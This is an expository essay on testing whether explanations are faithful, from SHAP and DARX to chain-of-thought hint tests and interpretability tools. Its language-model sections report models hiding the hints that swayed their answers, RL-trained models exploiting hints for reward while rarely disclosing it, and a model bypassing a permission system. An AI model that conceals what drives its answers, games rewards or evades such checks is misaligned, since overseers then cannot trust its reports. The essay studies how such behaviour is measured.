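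The attribution for negative news violates only the structural condition. Changing the news lowers the event's probability from 0.60 to 0, so calling it a supporting feature is correct. But the news acts through consumer confidence, and SHAP's explanation links it directly to the event.

### When every attribution has the wrong sign

A feature's Shapley value can also have the opposite sign from the effect of changing that feature. Suppose a classifier has two features, each either on (1) or off (0), and its probabilities for the positive label are as follows.

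| | Feature 2 on | Feature 2 off |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 on | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Feature 1 off | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The input to explain has both features on, so the probability is 0.7. To compute the Shapley values, treat all four combinations as equally common and write $v(S)$ for the average probability when the features in $S$ are held on:

$$v(\varnothing) = 0.625, \quad v(\{1\}) = 0.8, \quad v(\{2\}) = 0.75, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 0.7$$

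Each Shapley value averages a feature's effect when it comes first and when it comes second:

$$\begin{aligned} \phi_1 &= \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.8 - 0.625) + (0.7 - 0.75)\right] = +0.0625 \\ \phi_2 &= \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.75 - 0.625) + (0.7 - 0.8)\right] = +0.0125 \end{aligned}$$

Both features therefore appear to support the prediction. Yet switching off feature 1 raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.8, and switching off feature 2 raises it to 0.9. Under the dialectical condition, both count against the prediction.

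A defender of Shapley values can reply that they are meant to divide the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, $0.7 - 0.625 = 0.075$, fairly among the features, not to predict the result of switching feature 1 off. A fair division has to include what each feature contributes both when the other is unknown and when it is known. Learning that feature 1 is on raises the expected probability by 0.175 when feature 2 is unknown, and lowers it by 0.05 when feature 2 is already known to be on. Feature 1's Shapley value is the average of these two effects.

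This defence is sound, but it doesn't help someone in the patient's position. They want to know what would happen if one value changed and everything else stayed the same, and they could easily mistake a positive attribution for the answer. Shapley values are more useful to someone who wants to divide responsibility for an unusual prediction among all the features. It is a mistake to use one set of numbers for both purposes without telling the reader which purpose they serve.

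The conflict in this example comes from the interaction between the features. In an additive model with yes-or-no features, switching a feature with a positive Shapley value always lowers the output, and switching one with a negative value always raises it. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) points out that SHAP provably "does the right thing" in simple additive models, which people can already read directly, but that this falls far short of solving the general problem.

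### What LIME, SHAP and DARX guarantee

Albini and colleagues prove that neither LIME nor SHAP is guaranteed to meet the naive or the dialectical condition. The financial classifier is their counterexample for SHAP. They also added spurious features to trained classifiers and found that LIME used them in its explanations. Neither method is guaranteed to meet the structural condition either, because both link input features directly to the output. They can meet it only when the model has all those direct links.

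SDA-LIME and SDA-SHAP are variants designed to fix the structural problem by applying the original methods one step at a time. In the financial example, SDA-SHAP first attributes the drop in confidence to the devaluation, the housing market and the news. It then attributes the external event to the share price trend and the drop in confidence. All these links exist in the model, so the structural condition holds. But SDA-SHAP gives the devaluation an attribution of +0.04 for the drop in confidence, even though changing the devaluation leaves the probability of the drop at 0.60. The variants therefore don't guarantee the naive or the dialectical condition.

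The researchers' own method, DARX (dialectically accurate relational explanation), does guarantee all three. For each direct link in the model, it tries every alternative value for the variable at the start of the link. DARX reports the link as supporting if all the alternatives lower the probability of the value predicted for the variable at the end, and as opposing if they all raise it. Otherwise it leaves the link out.

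In DARX's output for the financial input, negative news supports the drop in confidence and the healthy housing market opposes it. The drop in confidence supports the external event, which the share price trend opposes, and the devaluation doesn't appear.

DARX always meets the conditions because it uses them as its rules for choosing reasons, so its perfect record is not independent evidence that its explanations are good. Albini and colleagues present DARX as a proof that a method can meet the conditions, not as an advance in explaining Bayesian networks.

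Someone who follows the links in a DARX from end to end can draw a false conclusion even when every link is accurate. The table shows that the healthy housing market does not make the external event less likely, although the links suggest that it does, since the market opposes the drop in confidence and the drop supports the event. Changing the housing market raises the probability of a drop in confidence from 0.60 to 1, but the classifier already predicted a drop, and the second step uses only that prediction, not its probability. Someone who tried to influence the event through the housing market would therefore repeat the patient's experience. A tester should also check how the input features affect the final output.

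### How often LIME and SHAP broke the conditions

To find out whether violations are common in practice, Albini and colleagues explained predictions from seven classifiers. Two were naive Bayes classifiers, which assume that features are independent within each class. One was a tree-augmented version that allows some dependence. Two were chains of more general Bayesian classifiers, and two were chains of decision trees. The table gives the percentage of stated reasons that violated each condition, averaged over 100 samples.

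| Data | Classifier | SHAP: naive | SHAP: structural | SHAP: dialectical | LIME: naive | LIME: structural | LIME: dialectical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | Naive Bayes | 0 | 0 | 16.4 | 0 | 0 | 17.1 |
| German | Naive Bayes | 0 | 0 | 54.6 | 0 | 0 | 49.6 |
| California | Tree-augmented | 0 | 0 | 16.8 | 0 | 0 | 16.8 |
| Insurance | Bayesian chain | 0 | 67.1 | 78.8 | 59.6 | 89.3 | 93.1 |
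| Child | Bayesian chain | 0 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 63.7 | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| HELOC | Decision-tree chain | 51.8 | 100 | 94.4 | 62.2 | 100 | 97.9 |
| Lending Club | Decision-tree chain | 16.2 | 100 | 94.5 | 73.0 | 100 | 98.6 |

The paper's figures show that SHAP violated the naive condition on both decision-tree chains, although the text says it doesn't. On HELOC, more than half of SHAP's reasons were features that made no difference to the prediction when changed alone. LIME did worse on every chain.

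A structural rate of 100 per cent means that SHAP described none of the chain's internal steps, not that all its attributions were wrong. A SHAP attribution indicates that a feature contributes to the output, but not that it does so directly. In a chain, a real contribution may pass through an intermediate prediction, as the news's contribution does in the financial example.

Some of the dialectical violations probably occur because the condition is strict. In a naive Bayes classifier with two classes and only yes-or-no features, switching a feature always moves the probability in the same direction, whatever values the other features have, so exact Shapley values can't have the wrong sign. The violations on the Shuttle and German data presumably come from features with three or more values, or from approximations in the SHAP software.

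Features with several values often fail the dialectical condition because it requires *every* alternative value to have the same effect. Suppose a model's estimate of risk rises steadily over five age bands. For someone in the middle band, a lower band would reduce the estimate and a higher one would increase it. Age then can't be a supporting or an opposing reason, so DARX leaves it out even if it affects the estimate more than any other feature. Age can be a reason only for people in the lowest and highest bands.

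Ties have the same effect. In Rago and colleagues' model for deciding whether to play outside, low and medium temperatures are equally likely when it rains, and also when it doesn't. High temperatures are strongly associated with rain. On a day with a medium temperature, changing the temperature to high would make rain more likely, but changing it to low wouldn't change the probability. The medium temperature therefore doesn't qualify as a reason against rain. Decision trees produce many ties, because two values on the same side of a threshold lead to the same result. This may partly explain the very high dialectical rates for the decision-tree chains.

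The rates also count every wrong non-zero attribution as one violation, whether it is 0.001 or 0.5. A tester would want to know how large the wrong attributions were before calling a method misleading.

Explaining the chains one step at a time lowered the dialectical rate on the Child network from 75.4 per cent for SHAP to 21.2 per cent for SDA-SHAP. On HELOC the rate fell only from 94.4 to 77.9 per cent, and a quarter of SDA-SHAP's reasons still violated the naive condition. *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* had earlier reported an experiment in which explanations based on LIME and SHAP broke a similar rule, called dialectical monotonicity. The same group designed both the rules and the experiments.

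### What users expected plus and minus to mean

Some supporting features don't raise the probability, but this matters only if people reading an explanation expect them to. The case for the dialectical condition therefore depends on that expectation. Albini and colleagues tested it with 72 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, of whom 40 passed the attention checks.

The participants answered six questions about the Shuttle classifier, which recommends automatic or manual control from features such as wind direction and sky condition. Each question showed a DARX as a diagram, with green arrows marked plus for supporting features and red arrows marked minus for opposing ones, and gave the probability of the recommendation (0.979 in one example). Participants could answer that adding another supporting or opposing feature would raise the probability, lower it or leave it the same,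 or that they didn't know.

Most answers matched the researchers' expectation that a supporting feature would raise the probability and an opposing one would lower it. The share of expected answers was significantly above half ($p$ well below 0.001). This is a stricter test than comparing it with chance, since choosing at random among the four options would give the expected answer only a quarter of the time. Participants who answered more consistently were more likely to agree with the researchers.

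Asking people is a reasonable method here, because the study is about what a plus sign means to them, not whether an explanation is true. But it would be surprising if they had taken a green plus sign to mean anything else. The question also fits the Shapley reading, in which adding a positive contribution raises the prediction. To separate the two readings, the researchers could have shown people a complete explanation and asked what would happen if one of its features changed. A comparison with LIME or SHAP diagrams would have shown whether people draw false conclusions from them.

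### What single changes miss

All the naive and dialectical checks change one variable at a time, so they can miss the combined effect of several features. In the two-feature example, switching off either feature raises the probability, but switching off both lowers it from 0.7 to 0.1. If both features link directly to the output, DARX reports two opposing reasons and no supporting ones. A reader would conclude that the classifier made its prediction despite these features, but without them it would have predicted the other label.

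DARX can return an empty explanation when features are redundant. If two features can substitute for each other, changing only one has no effect, so neither qualifies as a reason. The empty explanation meets all three conditions because it contains no reason that could violate them.

This is part of a wider gap, since the conditions check only the reasons an explanation gives, not those it leaves out. The bank's explanation, which mentioned the applicant's income but not her gender, could pass every check. Albini and colleagues left omissions for later work, partly because a short explanation has to drop some relevant features. DARX can't select only the convenient reasons, because it includes every link that qualifies.

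Explanations built from sets of features handle joint effects better. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, look for a smallest set of features whose current values are sufficient for the classification. In the two-feature example, with a threshold of 0.5, either feature is sufficient by itself, because the classifier predicts the positive label whenever at least one of them is on.

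A set doesn't have to guarantee the prediction to be useful. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) measures how often the prediction stays the same when the features in a set keep their values and the others vary:

$$\frac{\text{inputs that match } x \text{ on the set and get the same label}}{\text{inputs that match } x \text{ on the set}}$$

In the example, this is 2 out of 2 if the set contains feature 1, and 3 out of 4 if it is empty. The paper gives a practical way to count these inputs for naive Bayes classifiers after rounding their probabilities. In its experiments, rounding to four decimal places did not reduce accuracy. The measure depends only on the label, so it wouldn't reflect that switching off feature 1 raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.8. A tester could use both this measure and the dialectical condition, since they detect different mistakes.

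The main practical argument for checking single changes is that it takes little computation, while checking every combination of features soon becomes impractical. The time to produce a DARX grows in proportion to the total number of values the variables can take. With 30 variables of four values each, a DARX requires about 120 predictions. At the speeds Albini and colleagues measured, this would take less than a millisecond for their simplest classifier and about 52 seconds for their slowest.

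The approach is also harder to apply to models other than those the researchers tested. A neural network that outputs probabilities is a probabilistic classifier, but continuous features first have to be divided into a limited number of values, and the verdict may depend on where the divisions fall. A network also doesn't come with a list of meaningful intermediate variables. Albini and colleagues suggest extracting a causal model from the network to serve as its structure, but someone would then have to show that the extracted model was accurate. As in the removal test, changing one feature can also produce an input that could never occur.

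The naive and dialectical checks are still worth running on any attribution that people might act on, provided the data is tabular and each feature has a modest number of values. Albini and colleagues describe Altruist, a similar tool by Mollas and colleagues, which changes feature values and compares the model's response with what each attribution would lead a user to expect. Altruist can separate the truthful parts of an attribution from the untruthful ones, whatever method produced the attribution.

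It is unclear how widely other researchers have adopted the three definitions. *Computational argumentation*, the editorial for the journal issue containing the 2023 paper, summarises them but doesn't apply them. Other papers, such as the 2025 comparison of explanations for intrusion detectors, still use "descriptive accuracy" for tests that remove features.

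## Checking explanations of language models

Researchers who study language models mostly call descriptive accuracy *faithfulness*, and the explanations they study tend to take different forms. A model may describe its own reasoning in sentences, or researchers may name the internal parts they think produce a behaviour or describe a network's internal state in words.

The removal test can't directly score explanations that a language model writes, because they don't rank input features. If a model writes that it chose answer B because a reaction releases heat, the tester has no list of top-ranked words to delete. Instead, the tester has to work out what else would be true of the model if the explanation were right, and check whether it is.

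### A model's own account of its reasoning

Many recent language models write a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. As an explanation, a chain of thought claims that these steps led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) notes that the model's actual reasoning is hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in its behaviour. The most common test plants a cause and checks whether the account mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, runs it as follows:

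1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a sentence about a Stanford professor who believes the answer is B.
3. Count the hint as influential if the answer changed and the new answer is the hinted one.
4. In those cases only, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which it does.

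Young took the six types of hint from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. Young reports that when hints influenced the models in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for a higher training score, the models disclosed this in their reasoning in less than 2 per cent of cases.

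Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, excluding a hint that only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size accounted for little of the difference.

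An explanation can misrepresent what a model's answer depends on by leaving something out, even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question. When the prompt also includes a professor's opinion that the answer is B, the model answers B and writes three steps of chemistry that lead to B, without mentioning the opinion. Someone who took those steps as the full explanation would expect the model to answer B without the opinion too, but it answered C.

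Every explanation leaves something out, but the hint is hard to dismiss as a detail because it is the only thing that differed between the two runs. A better objection is that the hint may have led the model to look for arguments for B and then rely on them. The steps would then be true but incomplete. The hint test can't distinguish this case from one in which the steps played no part in the answer, though a reader would draw the same false conclusion in both.

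### What the hint test can get wrong

The faithfulness rate depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent. The rate rose to 82.6 per cent when a panel of three language models also judged the cases that the search had missed. It was 69.7 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The table compares the last two methods.

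| Hint | What it tells the model | Influenced cases | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | An expert believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag in the question gives B as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The grading system expects B | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
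| Unethical | Someone got B from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The methods disagree most about the expert's opinion. In 883 of those cases, the search or the panel found an acknowledgement and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't, while the opposite happened twice. A chain of thought can mention the professor and then argue for B as if the opinion had made no difference. The mention is enough to alert a careful reader, but the chain of thought is still a misleading description of the model, so the stricter standard seems right for measuring descriptive accuracy.

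The choice of method also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the search and panel (98.9 per cent) but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3 per cent). DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's study and 74.8 per cent in Young's with Claude Sonnet 4. Young suggests that the gap comes from more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

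Answers can also change by chance, and Young asked each question only once without a hint and once with each hint. Suppose that adding any irrelevant sentence would change 6 per cent of a model's answers, spread evenly over the other three options. Then 2 per cent of all answers would change to the hinted option regardless of the hint's content. Consistency hints counted as influential in about 11 per cent of runs, so nearly a fifth of those cases would be false positives, and an explanation that left out the hint would be correct. The problem would be minor for the unethical hints, which counted as influential in 54 per cent of runs. Running each version of the question many times would show how large the problem is.

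A model could also score 100 per cent on the test by ending every chain of thought with "the hint influenced me", because the test includes only cases where that is true. A fair test would add cases in which the hint made no difference. Even a correct acknowledgement covers only the hint, so the rest of the account may still be wrong.

Many users see only the final answer and not the chain of thought. Young used a cruder keyword search and found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had acknowledged in their reasoning. However, the instructions asked the models to select exactly one answer, so some final answers may have contained too little explanation to mention the hint.

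### Testing stated reasoning without hints

Real prompts seldom contain a planted hint, and the causes of an answer are usually unknown. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* therefore looks for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions. One sign is a model contradicting itself, for instance by answering yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" If it argues differently each time, the arguments probably didn't determine the answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

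Researchers can also apply the removal test to the reasoning text. If the steps produced the answer, deleting them should change the model's probabilities for the possible answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checked such a measure on two models that an independent criterion had ranked by faithfulness. Deleting the reasoning caused a smaller shift in the more faithful model, the opposite of what the measure should show. The paper concludes that the measure is unreliable when used alone.

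The cause may be redundancy, as with input features. On an easy question, a model might follow its written steps when it has them but still be able to reach the same answer without them.

Madsen also tested the explanations that models give when asked to justify their answers. He found that the faithfulness of these explanations, like that of attributions, depends on the model and the task.

### Circuits

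A *circuit* is a set of parts inside a network, and their connections, that researchers claim produces a certain behaviour. In a well-known 2023 study, Wang and colleagues examined how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They identified a circuit that they claimed produces this answer.

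To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and compare the output with that of the whole network. This is the keep-only test applied to the network's parts instead of the input's features. The result depends on what researchers substitute for the outputs of the disabled parts.

Suppose the score measures how strongly a network prefers "Mary" to "John", and is the sum of contributions from three parts. Part A contributes 3 points in the original sentence and −3 when the two names are swapped. Part B contributes 2 in both versions, so it favours "Mary" whatever the sentence says. Part C contributes 1 in the original and 0 in the swapped version. The network therefore scores 6 on the original sentence. A researcher claims that part A alone is the circuit, and disables B and C.

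| How the researcher disables a part | Score with only A working | Share of the full score | Score with A disabled too | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set its output to zero | 3 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Use its average over both sentences | 5.5 | 92% | 2.5 | 86% |
| Use its output from the swapped sentence | 5 | 83% | −1 | 86% |

The correction subtracts whatever score remains when the researcher disables every part, including the circuit:

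$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the score of the whole network, $m(C)$ the score with only the circuit working, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with everything disabled. Without the correction, the average attributes points to part A that don't come from it.

The remaining disagreement is about part B. Leaving B's constant preference in place is reasonable if the claim is that A picks out the right name from the sentence, and A then does well. If the claim is that A accounts for the whole score, leaving out B is a fault, which setting B to zero exposes. However, a part may never output zero in normal use, which raises the same difficulty as unnatural inputs. In a real network the parts interact, so using the average and using the swapped sentence may give different results, although they agree here. Trying at least one alternative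 is worthwhile, as it is with replacement values for input features. The circuit's size also matters, because a circuit that contains the whole network always recovers 100 per cent.

### Same output, different steps

A circuit can reproduce a network's outputs while the researcher's account of how it works is wrong. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness* if its steps also match the model's internal steps. More exactly, it is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that the activations $s_i$ it predicts at each layer $i$ closely match the network's actual activations $x_i$. (Activations are the numbers that a network computes on the way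 from input to output.)

Suppose a network takes two numbers $a$ and $b$, computes their sum and their difference, and multiplies the sum by the difference. A researcher explains that the network squares both numbers and subtracts one square from the other.

| | First intermediate value | Second intermediate value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, $a = 5$, $b = 3$ | $5 + 3 = 8$ | $5 - 3 = 2$ | $8 \times 2 = 16$ |
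| Explanation | $5^2 = 25$ | $3^2 = 9$ | $25 - 9 = 16$ |

The outputs agree for every pair of numbers, because $(a+b)(a-b) = a^2 - b^2$. The explanation is behaviourally perfect and still misdescribes the steps.

Comparing the intermediate values is harder in practice. A real network might store the 8 as a pattern spread over hundreds of activations, so the tester needs a rule for translating the pattern into a number. If the rule is too flexible, it can make the wrong explanation appear correct, because it can calculate 25 and 9 from the sum, 8, and the difference, 2.

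Intervening on the network helps to rule this out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for treating a pattern of activations as a representation of a property. The pattern has to carry information about the property, the network has to use that information, and a researcher has to be able to make the network misrepresent the property by inserting a pattern from another input. In the example, a researcher could replace the pattern for a sum of 8 with one for a sum of 10. If the network multiplies the sum by the difference, its output should change from 16 to 20. The explanation in terms of squares doesn't include computing a sum, so it doesn't predict this change.

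In an appendix to the preprint, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation that predicts the activations at every layer, and whose activations meet the three conditions, is probably close to the truth, because its success would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. This seems right for explanations of this kind. They also suggest that a circuit that passes a suitable statistical test is probably explanatorily faithful. This is less convincing if the test compares only outputs, since the explanation in terms of squares would pass it.

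How closely an explanation of a language model has to match the model depends on the explanation's purpose, as with other explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that anyone interpreting a network has to choose a level of precision and a way to measure it.

Even an accurate circuit explains only the network's probabilities for the next word or part of a word. An AI system may generate thousands of words, search the web, or combine several models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that explaining the network may not be enough to explain how such a system behaves.

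### Describing activations in words

Other tools translate activations directly into words. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a free-form description of an activation. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation into a few active features, each with a short description. Such a description is a claim that the network represents a certain concept at a certain point in the text. People often also treat it as evidence of why the model behaved as it did.

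*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested whether these tools help anyone predict what a model will do. It collects test cases with a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which runs a target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses, makes various edits to the prompt to find the cause, and collects 30 new responses after each one.

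In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that the range was 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Names such as `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` didn't. Gemma probably relied on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

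Measuring the effects of edits is a good way to test any explanation of behaviour written as a sentence. The tester works out which edit should change the behaviour if the explanation is true, makes that edit, and counts how often the behaviour changes. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, because many of CHIVE's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

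To evaluate the tools, they turned each edit into a claim that it would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded the borderline cases in between. The false claims came from edits that the investigator had thought worth trying, so they weren't obviously wrong.

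Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline, it saw only the transcript (the prompt and the response). In the other conditions, it could also use one of the three tools, but it couldn't change the prompt or the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment. The table shows the change in AUC from the baseline for 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUC is the chance of rating a true claim above a false one.

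| Tool | Up to 2 uses per claim | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | −0.002 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | −0.008 | −0.012 | −0.006 |
| Sparse autoencoder | +0.003 | −0.005 | −0.001 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, or with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

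The predictor used the tools' output, which sometimes helped. On the `randomNum` case, the autoencoder's description mentioned a random integer between min and max, which pointed to the parameter names. But other descriptions missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but almost never connected the two. For the true claims, the autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

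The same kinds of tool had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. In such tests, a concept that appears in the activations but not in the conversation is a strong clue to what the model is hiding. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt itself, so there may be no such concept to find.

### Useful for prediction and true of the model

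An explanation's accuracy depends only on the explanation and the model, but its usefulness for prediction also depends on what the predictor already knows and what they have to predict.

A true description can be useless. If a tool reports that Gemma represents animation while reading the script, it may well be right, but the predictor can already see that the script is about animation, and knowing this doesn't help predict the effect of renaming a parameter. The explanation in terms of squares, by contrast, is false but still useful to someone who only wants to know the network's output.

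Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write explanations of their own behaviour, then gave them to other models that had to predict the effects of prompt edits. The same explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The negative result therefore shows that, on average, the tools' descriptions gave a capable predictor no measurable information about the effects of these edits beyond what was already in the transcript. It doesn't show whether the descriptions were true or false. To find out, a researcher could use the kind of intervention that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, such as altering the activations that supposedly represent the parameter names and checking whether Gemma's error disappears.

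The result matters most when people use descriptions of activations to claim that something caused a behaviour. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic often uses such descriptions in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. One example is a finding that a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the system had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, and a description of its activations doesn't establish that. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive evidence until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

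They also give reasons why the tools might do better in system cards than in their experiment. CHIVE mostly finds simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes, and a network may more distinctly represent something like deceiving a grader. Investigators can also concentrate on unusually specific or surprising descriptions. But most of the case studies don't report what a careful reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

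Defenders of the tools sometimes say that the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older models a description of each behaviour without the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the harder problem is often finding out which plausible explanation is true.

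### Whether a model can predict itself better than an observer

A model's own account might deserve special weight if the model had access to information about itself that an observer lacks. Karvonen and colleagues looked for this advantage by training models to answer yes or no to CHIVE's claims about the models' own behaviour. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B both improved substantially, including on prompts from a different source.

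They also improved on a version of the hint test, although the training contained no hints. They had to say whether the model's answer would change without the hint. Unlike Young's test, this one included cases in which the hint matched the answer the model gave anyway, so always answering yes wouldn't have produced a good score.

However, Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well from the transcript alone on the claims from new investigations. Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Earlier studies of this question, which used hints, had conflicting results. At least these two small models seem to have learned to predict their own behaviour from the training examples, which an outside observer could learn from just as well.
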